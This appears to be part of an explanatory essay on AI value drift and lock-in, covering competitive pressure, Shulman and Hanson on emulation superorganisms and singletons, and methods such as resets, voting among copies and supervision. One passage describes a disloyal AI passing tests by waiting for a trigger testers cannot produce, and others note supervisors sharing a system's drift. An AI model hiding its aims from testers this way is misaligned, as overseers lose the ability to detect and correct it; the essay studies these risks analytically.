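The cathedral company also has to stay committed to building cathedrals through fifty years of learning and every replacement of its own software, so it has to check that each successor still aims to build a cathedral. A rival that accepts any powerful successor can skip these checks. Keeping its values stable therefore puts the cathedral company at a disadvantage, and the size of that disadvantage depends on how AI systems produce their successors.

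In one possible future, a single system improves itself so fast that it outpaces everyone else, and it keeps its original goal. In a second, many systems share the economy, and each can design successors with exactly its own values, so the initial mix of values lasts. In a third, nobody can check a successor perfectly, and values keep changing through both accident and competition. The hypothesis requires something like the third future, which is plausible if AI systems have entangled values.

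Even so, carelessness has a cost of its own, because a careless system's successors may not share its values. Made-up numbers show how the two costs interact:

| | Careful lineage | Careless lineage |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in resources per generation | 2.0 times | 2.1 times |
| Share that keeps the values each time | 99% | 90% |
| Growth in resources serving the original values | 1.98 times | 1.89 times |

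After 20 generations, the careless lineage has 2.7 times the resources of the careful one, but about 88% of them serve other values. The careful lineage devotes about 2.5 times as much to its original goal as the careless one does, so a founder who cares about that goal should choose caution. But the careless lineage's descendants own 73% of the whole economy, and their share is rising. Their faster growth creates the pressure towards drift, and would do so even if every founder regretted it.

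In *Decoupling deliberation from competition*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano hopes to separate deliberation from competition. Deliberation is how people work out what they want, by thinking, learning and talking. Competition includes making money, running campaigns and fighting wars. At present, competing for many years makes someone a different person. With trustworthy AI systems, people could delegate the competing and deliberate for as long as they like, then direct the systems to use whatever influence the systems had gained. People's conclusions would then not depend on which ideas best helped them win.

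Christiano recognises that the separation would be imperfect. Alice and Bob need to talk to each other to deliberate well, but either could use the conversation to manipulate the other, and each would then want to become smarter faster to defend against this. Competition also checks bad thinking, because a community with badly mistaken beliefs usually loses influence. Commenters disagree about how much people need this check, and specifically about whether only a few groups go wrong and competition weeds them out, or almost every group goes wrong. One commenter saw little evidence that permanent backsliding would be widespread.

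The plan depends on AI systems that remain loyal to their owners while they compete and learn. If they can't, Christiano expects that the best way to compete will be to build systems whose goal is to compete, and that those systems will end up competing with their owners. So the possibility of separating values from competition does not by itself refute the hypothesis. It shows that competition need not reward any particular final goal, provided that a system can keep its goal at little competitive disadvantage.

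### Shulman and Hanson on organisations of copies

Carl Shulman has argued that the stable option could actually be more productive. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), he considers emulated workers who are willing to be deleted for the sake of a group's shared aims. He calls such a group a superorganism. It would work roughly like this:

1. Save a worker's state often, and find the moment of peak productivity.
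2. When a short task comes in, run a copy from that moment.
3. Delete the copy when it finishes, and use the computer for a fresh one.

People work much worse when they are tired, bored or distracted, so Shulman thought avoiding these states might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. Superorganisms could also try different training methods on thousands of copies and keep the best results. In a market where wages barely cover the cost of computing, even a small advantage would let them outbid other workers for hardware.

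The same routine limits drift, since it resets the worker after every task. Shulman proposed replacing copies regularly to prevent what he called "ideological drift". If efficient firms delete and replace copies anyway, they get stable values without losing efficiency, and the third premise fails for this kind of work. Shulman applied a similar argument to intelligent programs in general in a talk that January, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*.

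In his reply, *Shulman On Superorgs* (2011), Hanson observes that both evolution and human organisations achieve strong loyalty on a small scale, as within a body or a team, but much less in a species or a nation. As the parts of a large system adapt to different local conditions, their values may diverge. Finding and removing the differences could take a lot of effort, especially if a mind's values are hard to separate from the rest of it.

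Hanson also thinks an organisation of brief copies would innovate less. Suppose one copy learns to repair turbines and another to negotiate contracts. There may be no way to merge them into a single mind with both skills, and a single mind trained for the average task may be worse at each job than a specialist. He argues that contracts, property rights and trade would provide most of the gains from coordination without shared values. A copy could agree to the terms of its life, including when it will end, before anyone creates it.

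The objection about innovation is the most relevant to drift, because resetting a system discards what it has learned, much as deleting an AI agent's notes does. For short tasks, that loss may be acceptable. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson himself expects short-lived copies to do most of the work, because they cut costs by a factor of two or three, even though they lose the chance to learn from their tasks.

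Hanson also accepts that workers in the same range of jobs would often be copies of one intensively trained mind, which would make it easier for them to agree on values. His disagreement with Shulman is mainly about scale. On either account, an economy could have millions of workers reacting to events all day while only a few continuing minds accumulate lessons. Drift would be most likely in those continuing minds, and there would be few enough of them for an organisation to watch closely.

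Shulman thought competition could sometimes undermine stability. If a software change made emulations more productive but risked insanity or altered values, competitive pressure could force everyone to adopt it, and the resulting population might be one that earlier generations would consider worthless. Resetting emulations to a saved state prevents gradual drift, but an organisation that does this could still lose to a rival with a better saved state and different values.

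### A power without rivals

Shulman's remedy is a singleton, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a single decision-making agency at the top of the world order. The argument from competition doesn't apply to a singleton because it has no rival to overtake it. If it gives up a tenth of its growth to keep its values, it ends up poorer than it could have been, but nobody else gains the difference. It would still have to respond to diseases and asteroids, and its own departments might compete with one another. But it could restrain that competition, and natural threats do not adapt faster because the singleton learns faster.

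Shulman thought superorganisms would make such a power easier to establish. Copies of one trusted mind could staff an army, a police force and a civil service. An economy that doubles in weeks could give one country an overwhelming lead before others responded. Several countries might also establish such a power by treaty. Each would supply copies for joint inspection teams. These copies could send only short, public messages and would regularly be reset to a saved state, so that no country had to fear them as spies. A treaty with enough members would itself amount to a singleton.

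Hanson thinks it unlikely that one small AI system will suddenly outgrow the rest of the world, because most innovation has come in many small steps and rivals have become better at copying it. In *On Value Drift*, he accepts that a world government might prevent the changes that competition brings, but he considers it too hard and too dangerous to attempt for now. His doubts about loyalty on a large scale also count against such a government.

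If the other two claims in the hypothesis were true, freedom from rivals would not be enough to prevent drift. With a *k* of 41, the larger of the rough human estimates, a singleton that wanted to keep its values for a million years would have to take about 24,000 years to learn what a person learns in one year at a new job. It could hardly govern anything at that speed. To govern and still keep its values that long, it would need a much higher *k*, and without competition it would at least have the time and money to look for one.

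If no such power ever exists, the values of whoever controls most of the world's resources will probably keep changing, even if many individual systems keep theirs fixed. Selection and luck would be enough to cause this. The speed of the change would depend on how quickly resources change hands and how much the winners' values differ from the losers', and a learner's reaction time determines neither.

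The fifth premise is weakest here because a system that falls behind in such a world need not disappear. In the earlier example, the careful systems' share fell to 1% after 66 doublings, but their resources had doubled 59 times. Similarly, emulations in Hanson's scenario outcompete humans at almost every job, but he told Klein that he expects humans to live comfortably on the margins of the new society, collectively rich and getting richer. An AI system that guarded a constitution could perhaps live on its investments in the same way, learning slowly and not competing. It would then depend on more powerful systems to respect its property, and their values might change.

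## Engineering: methods for preventing drift and what they cost

A power without rivals could devote substantial resources to keeping its values, and *AGI and Lock-in* describes how it could use those resources. Finnveden and colleagues mostly assume the harder case, in which AI systems have entangled values and some of them drift as they learn. They argue that an institution made of such systems could still pursue its original goals, much as a bank keeps accurate accounts although every clerk makes mistakes. They think it more likely than not that the institution could practically eliminate any internal source of drift it wanted to remove.

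They are especially confident that a civilisation could remain stable if it stayed on Earth for millions of years, because it could stop growing and inventing. To last a trillion years, it would have to leave before the Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable, and it might meet aliens on the way. Leaving aliens aside, they guess that a trillion years of stability is possible, but they firmly defend only a probability of at least 20%.

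The least certain part of Finnveden and colleagues' case concerns the AI systems' motives. Nobody yet knows how to reliably build a system that shares an institution's goals. The researchers think an institution without rivals would find this easier, because it could make do with AI of roughly human ability, use slow and expensive methods, and accept goals close to the intended ones. It would then have to stop those goals from changing as the systems learned.

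### Protecting the stored values

A stray particle can flip a stored bit (a zero or a one), and over a billion years such flips would ruin an unprotected file. The remedy is to store several copies of each bit and regularly reset them all to the majority value. A reply in the discussion of Finnveden and colleagues' essay calculated how much extra storage this would take for a petabyte, or 8 quadrillion bits, assuming that each bit has a 1.5 in 100 billion chance of flipping on any given day and that the computer restores the majority value once a day.

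| Copies of each bit | State of the file after a billion years |
|---|---|
| 1 | Each bit has a 0.4% chance of never having flipped |
| 3 | At least a million bits are probably wrong |
| 5 | There is a 99.99% chance that every bit is right |

Five copies are so reliable because three of them would have to flip on the same day to corrupt a bit, and the chance of that is about 3 in 10³² for any one bit. An earthquake could still destroy all five at once, so the plan also includes keeping all five copies at each of five distant sites, which takes 25 times the original storage.

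Calculations can also be protected, most simply by breaking them into parts, running each part on several machines, and passing on the most common result. The chance of an error falls exponentially with the number of machines, so a much longer calculation needs only a few more. If each additional machine makes an error ten times less likely, going from a million operations to a billion takes three more machines to keep the overall chance of error the same. In general, the number of machines grows with the logarithm of the number of operations.

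Error correction protects a goal in a separate file very well, but it does little for entangled values. When a network learns from a new example, the training program changes some of its weights. If that change also shifts the network's values, error correction preserves the shift, because every bit is exactly what the program wrote. In a discussion of *The Control Problem*, a critic complains of people who attribute a "magical quality" to error-correcting code by expecting it to work at every level of description of a system. That is a fair complaint against anyone who thinks preserving a system's bits guarantees that its aims stay the same. Finnveden and colleagues rely on error correction more modestly, to keep a perfect copy of the original system that the institution can return to.

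### Resetting a system before it drifts

Resetting a system to a saved state erases any drift since the save, so drift can't exceed what accumulates between resets. But a reset also erases what the system has learned since the save, so the system has to be able to do its job with what it can learn between resets.

The hypothesis about drift puts a limit on how long that stretch can be. Suppose a system makes one learning update per reaction time, so that its values shift noticeably after *k* updates. Suppose also that a task takes *n* updates' worth of learning, and that the owner resets the system every *r* updates. Then:

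- *r* must be less than *k*, or the system will drift noticeably before the reset.
- *r* must be at least *n*, or the system will never learn what the task requires.

Both are possible only if *n* is less than *k*, so resets work without loss only for tasks that can be learned in fewer than *k* updates.

By the rough human estimates, this limit could rule out some long training. One update is the year it takes to learn a new job, and a specialist doctor might train for twelve years. If drift counts as noticeable at one standard deviation, *k* is about 41 and the training fits easily. At half a standard deviation, *k* is about 8, and the doctor's values would shift noticeably before the training ended. The same limit applies to the note-keeping agents that simulated survey respondents. By very rough estimates of their drift, an agent running on GPT-4o could learn a job that took 100 conversations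 before its values shifted noticeably, but one running on the small Gemma model could not.

A careful owner would also leave a wide margin, because *k* is only a typical time. In the random-step model, about one system in 640 has already passed the threshold after a tenth of *k* updates.

Unlike a doctor, a software system can be copied after training. An institution can train one system, test it thoroughly, save the trained state and start every later copy from there, paying for the training only once. Finnveden and colleagues suggest looking for the smallest change to a trusted system that gives it a needed skill, and testing the result before using it. The training can still cause drift, but the institution has one trained state to examine instead of thousands.

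A saved state becomes outdated as the world changes. Suppose a copy needs 10 updates to do a job today, and each year of new developments adds one more. If a copy drifts after 41 updates (*k* = 41), resetting to today's state stops working after 31 years, because a fresh copy could no longer catch up before it drifted.

### Passing knowledge to a fresh copy

A fresh copy doesn't have to repeat everything its predecessors went through. Medical students learn in a few years what took doctors centuries to discover, and they skip most of the treatments that failed. If a fresh copy could absorb ten years of developments in one update, the 31 years in the example would become 310. If new knowledge replaced old knowledge fast enough, the amount a copy needed might level off below *k*, and the institution could keep resetting its systems forever.

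Such an institution would keep learning while its members' values kept returning to their starting point. Its drift ratio could be far higher than that of any system inside it, so the hypothesis might be false of the institution even if it is true of every mind in it.

This works only if the knowledge is passed on without the values. Human students learn from their teachers what to care about as well as which drugs work, which is partly why a profession's values can outlast its members or change with them. The same problem appeared in the trading experiments, where several undrifted models continued in the wrong direction after taking over a drifted model's record. If a drifted system writes the textbook, it can leave out a side effect or describe a patient's death as acceptable, and every fresh copy will start with that omission or judgment.

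An institution could restrict what passes between copies. It might allow measurements and proofs but no recommendations, or require a separate fresh copy to check each claim against the original data. These restrictions lose useful knowledge, since much of what an experienced worker knows is hard to write down and some of it is judgment about what matters. Tighter restrictions reduce how much drift can pass between copies, but they leave each new copy with more to learn for itself.

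### Voting among copies

Some drift is random, and a vote can remove it. Suppose three copies of a system judge a proposal separately and the majority decides. If each copy errs 10% of the time, independently of the others, the majority errs when exactly two copies are wrong or when all three are:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

If three copies of a system each err 10% of the time, independently of one another, a majority vote lowers the error rate to 2.8%. If all the errors instead come from one misleading argument that fools every copy, the majority errs as often as a single copy. If such an argument fools all three copies 2% of the time, and independent slips make up the rest of each copy's 10%, the majority errs 3.9% of the time. More copies can bring that close to 2% but not below it.

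Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, combined voting with a very strict form of reset. Their task was the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They gave every move to fresh copies of a small model, GPT-4.1 mini. Each copy received the strategy, the position of the disks and the previous move, and nothing else. The copies voted until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. If a copy is right with probability *p*, and only one wrong answer competes with the right one, the right answer reaches a lead of *d* votes first with probability

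1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*d*)

With *p* at 0.999, a single copy per move would make about a thousand mistakes over the whole puzzle. With a lead of three votes, the chance of any mistake is about 0.1%. A lead of four would keep the same risk for a puzzle a thousand times as long, so the overhead is again logarithmic. The system solved the puzzle without an error.

The position of the disks carries very little information from one copy to the next, so it could hardly transmit a change in values. The puzzle also suited voting. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, so every move had one right answer. They distinguish this kind of execution from insight, which includes working out a strategy, and left most of the work on insight for later. The copies' errors were also nearly independent. In a preliminary test on 10,000 moves, two runs never failed on the same move, though one move in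 the full run took 18 rounds of voting. To reduce shared errors, the researchers discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, since these tended to come from copies whose reasoning had gone wrong.

*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) interprets this design as a form of error correction, but its theory does not cover debates, where a message can be persuasive, confident and wrong. An institution would need something like a debate to decide what its founding principles imply for a technology its founders never imagined.

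### When copies make the same mistakes

On harder questions, AI systems' errors are strongly correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

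*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a formula for how correlation affects the spread of a group's average. It implies that *N* voters, whose correctness has an average correlation of *ρ*, are worth only

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 among nine models that judged the same items. Nine such judges are worth 2.2 independent votes, and a million would be worth 2.6. All nine were wrong about 51 items, when independent judges would be expected to share fewer than one such failure.

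A vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote can't identify which one. Nor can a vote choose a right answer that no model has given. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same 5.2% of problems in a mathematics test, although that estimate rests on only 17 problems.

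In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), groups of models chosen for their differences gave fewer wrong majority answers on all ten benchmarks. An institution that wants to preserve one set of values can't easily use this method, because copies of a single system share its blind spots and systems with different origins may have different values.

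These tests measured knowledge and reasoning, so they give only a rough idea of how voting would affect drift. In the random-step model, acting on the average of a group's values multiplies *k* by the number of independent votes. Raising *k* from 30 to the 12 million needed for a million years would take 400,000 independent copies. If the copies' random steps had a correlation of 0.391, no number of copies would raise *k* above about 77. Voting would not slow drift caused by a steady push in one direction, because the push would move all the copies together.

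In experiments, the small models that rewarded themselves drifted in different directions, so a vote among them might cancel much of the change. A vote among the models that learned from bad advice would pick the misaligned answer, because they all became misaligned in a similar way.

Voting also requires a short list of options. If each copy writes its own draft of a new law, two drafts will almost never match, so no draft is likely to win a majority. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a few systems could propose plans and a larger group could vote on whether each is safe. They compare this to the rule in some militaries that two operators must act together to launch a nuclear weapon.

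### Supervision by less experienced copies

A system that has worked on a problem for years knows the most about it but has also had the most time to drift. Finnveden and colleagues suggest having copies that have changed less supervise it. For example, an AI researcher might spend a year developing a new material, with each insight and design subject to approval by a copy that reads only the results. If the reviewer makes a tenth as many learning updates as the researcher, it takes ten times as long to drift as far, and it adds about a tenth to the total work. The reviewer may not know whether every step was the best one, but it can reject anything that looks catastrophic.

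The supervisors could compare the researcher's goals with their own understanding of what the institution wants. Alternatively, a central group of interpreters could settle what the institution wants, and supervisors would check only that the researcher was trying to follow the interpreters. Finnveden and colleagues tentatively prefer the second arrangement for complicated goals, because checking whether a system intends to follow a known source is simpler than checking whether it has absorbed a whole set of values. It would also keep distant parts of the institution from developing slightly different interpretations and eventually fighting over them. But everything would then depend on the interpreters, so the institution would want several groups of them.

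The interpreters could themselves be saved minds. When an unclear case came up, the institution would start them afresh, explain the case and ask for a ruling. They would have had no chance to drift beforehand, but they might drift while learning what the case required, and they could have a lot to learn if the world had changed a great deal.

Supervisors would also test systems in simulations of the emergencies in which betrayal would do the most harm. A disloyal system could defeat such tests by waiting for a signal that its testers cannot produce. For example, it could behave well until someone showed it the two prime factors of a particular enormous number. Multiplying two enormous primes is easy, but nobody knows a practical way for ordinary computers to recover them from the product, so no test would include them. Finnveden and colleagues propose that the institution closely supervise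 a system whenever it meets something so unusual, and that it examine the system's internal activity for signs that it is looking for such a signal. They think an institution willing to pay could probably develop AI transparent enough for this kind of examination, but they admit to significant uncertainty.

Supervisors may also drift if they study the same material as the system they are checking. If even one supervisor did not drift, it could report the problem, and the institution would reset the system and the other supervisors. But if the material misled every supervisor, none of them would report it.

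### Telling drift from learning

A supervisor that rejected every change would stop the institution from learning, so it needs a way to tell drift from other changes. Finnveden and colleagues describe three signs of drift, each of which suggests a test.

| Sign of drift | How to look for it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Plain contradiction of the original's stated values | Compare the two | It works only for values that the original stated clearly |
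| Condemnation by the original after a faithful summary | Have limited AI systems search for accurate summaries that would make the original object, or let the original question its successor | Incomplete summaries can cause false alarms |
| Judgments that depend on the order of the arguments | Start many copies from the saved state and vary the order | If all the copies have the same bias, they may all agree |

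The second test could easily produce more false alarms than correct ones. If one new idea in a thousand reflects drift, and the original catches every such idea but also wrongly rejects 5% of the sound ones, it would reject about 50 sound ideas for each bad one. Raising the threshold for rejection would spare more sound ideas but let more drift through, and no threshold avoids both kinds of mistake.

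The third test gets difficult when there are many arguments, because five arguments can be presented in 120 different orders and ten in more than 3.6 million. Copies could try a sample of these orders, discuss their disagreements, and advise on how to brief further copies. Finnveden and colleagues expect this to remove much, but perhaps not all, of the arbitrariness.

### Refusing to think further

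If an argument kept triggering these alarms, the institution could refuse to consider it. It would choose a safe, second-best answer to the question that had raised the argument, and simple AI systems would learn to recognise the argument and keep it away from everyone else. A more cautious institution could forbid philosophy altogether, since even incoherent values can last if nobody examines them. The most cautious could also halt technological development, so that nobody would have to interpret the founding values in a new situation.

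One reader asked how an institution could reliably filter out all reasoning that might exploit a flaw in its thinking. The respondent said the institution could be unreasonably conservative, but that this seemed like a bad idea. Most systems would do narrow jobs, a few would work on engineering, and none would do anything that looked like ethics. A later commenter questioned whether an institution could stop philosophy and keep technology, because deciding how to use a new technology safely often raises philosophical questions.

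An institution that halted everything would be stable, but it would not refute the hypothesis, because the formula ties drift to learning and this institution would have almost stopped learning. Finnveden and colleagues are most confident about this case, in which a civilisation could survive on Earth for millions of years in complete stagnation. Someone who believes in a fixed *k* could accept that and still deny that any institution can keep its values while it continues to learn. Stagnation could not last forever either, since a civilisation that stopped inventing before it could travel to other stars would be trapped when the Sun made the Earth uninhabitable.

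### A flaw that every copy shares

A reader of Finnveden and colleagues' essay described a failure that none of these methods would reliably catch. Suppose a civilisation has permanently committed itself to producing as much happiness as possible. One of its AI systems finds an apparently convincing argument that a new design would produce twice as much happiness from the same resources. The argument is wrong, but it convinces every mind in that civilisation because they all share a flaw in their reasoning, and the new design produces something other than happiness. Fresh copies approve the design because they have the same flaw, a vote is unanimous, and changing the order of the arguments makes no difference.

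The civilisation still wants happiness, so its values have not strictly drifted, but it has a false belief about how to get it, like a doctor who prescribes a useless drug. The future it produces may still be as worthless to its founders as if their values had been lost. The founders could try to avoid this by specifying one exact design for happiness, but any mistake in that design would then be permanent.

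The reply in the discussion broadly accepted this. A civilisation that keeps thinking can't be certain that it thinks well, but it can repeat its reasoning under many conditions and have many different minds review it. The reply's best guess was that a competent civilisation trying to get things right would probably succeed, because it would be hard to stay wrong forever with unlimited time and many open-minded people working on the question. It was more pessimistic about people strongly attached to their current views. This is a concern for lock-in, because an institution that goes to great lengths to preserve its values is likely to be attached to them.

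### The price of protection

The same reader argued that it makes little sense to call lock-in feasible without asking what achieving it would sacrifice. If the only workable method destroyed 99% of the future's potential value, that would be the most important thing to know about it.

Suppose, for illustration, that an unprotected civilisation has a 50% chance of drifting into something its founders would consider worthless, and that safeguards reduce that chance to 5% but use up 10% of everything the civilisation could achieve. With the safeguards, the founders can expect 0.9 × 0.95, or about 86%, of the full value, compared with 50% without them. The safeguards would be worthwhile as long as they used up less than about 47% of what the civilisation could achieve. If they used up 99%, the founders could expect less than 1% of the full value and would do much better without them.

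The methods differ enormously in how much they burden a civilisation. Another reader asked whether storing data 25 times over would leave it too weak to compete, but it would need to do this only for a few crucial files, such as the minds of its main decision-makers. It might want to prevent random errors anyway, since they could split it into quarrelling factions that a united enemy would easily defeat. Supervision is a greater burden because it takes up the time of capable minds. Refusing to think is the greatest burden, and nobody can estimate the loss because it consists of discoveries that nobody makes.

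Finnveden and colleagues expect a society with AGI to be rich enough to afford a lot of protection. They also observe that it would not have to buy it all at once. A government could first make itself stable for a few decades, then use that time to learn how to last for centuries. This makes lock-in easier to start, including by accident, since the arrangement might become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

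### Moral progress

If a slave-owning state in 1750 had saved the minds of its judges and consulted fresh copies of them whenever reformers proposed abolition, many of the copies would presumably have been confident that the reformers had broken a fundamental rule about property. The second test for drift would then have given a false alarm about one of the most important moral improvements in history.

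The usual reply is to protect a method of changing one's mind, such as democratic voting or moral reflection, and leave the conclusions open. The institution would still use resets, votes and supervision, but it would use them to keep bribery, manipulation and accidents from influencing the result. Moral progress may even require some stability, to prevent a later ruler from permanently imposing bad values.

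This is a good reply, but someone still has to choose the method. If the state of 1750 had protected its elections and courts from change, it would have protected institutions in which slaves could not vote and often could not testify. Its judges might have endorsed every later change those institutions produced without ever hearing from the people with the most reason to object. An institution could also allow changes to the method, but each such permission creates another way for values to drift.

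Finnveden and colleagues mention one way the conflict might disappear, though they claim only that it is not impossible. Perhaps all institutions that think hard enough about ethics eventually reach much the same conclusions, for example because there are moral facts to discover. Reflection would then lead away from mistaken founding values, and an institution could keep most sets of values only by refusing to think about them.

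### Whether resets wrong the systems

Applying most of these methods to people would be monstrous. Resetting a human mind every evening would destroy a day of that person's memories each time, and starting a thousand copies of a mind to hear a case and then deleting them might kill a thousand people. Finnveden and colleagues say that treating human minds this way would raise severe ethical problems, and that the interests of AI systems could also matter morally. They leave open whether an institution that used these methods would be a moral catastrophe.

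They offer two partial answers. First, what harms an artificial mind may differ greatly from what harms a human one, and it might be possible to design systems that a reset does not hurt. Second, an unscrupulous ruler might use these methods regardless, so people need to know whether they work. The second answer is a reason to study resets but does not justify using them.

Meyerson and colleagues suggest that dividing work into tiny steps for small models could reduce the chance of unintentionally creating a sentient system. That might make frequent resets acceptable for routine work, such as moving disks in a puzzle. Dividing the work would help much less with the saved judges, because a mind has to be sophisticated to work out what an old constitution implies for a new world. The institution would copy, question and erase these sophisticated minds most often.
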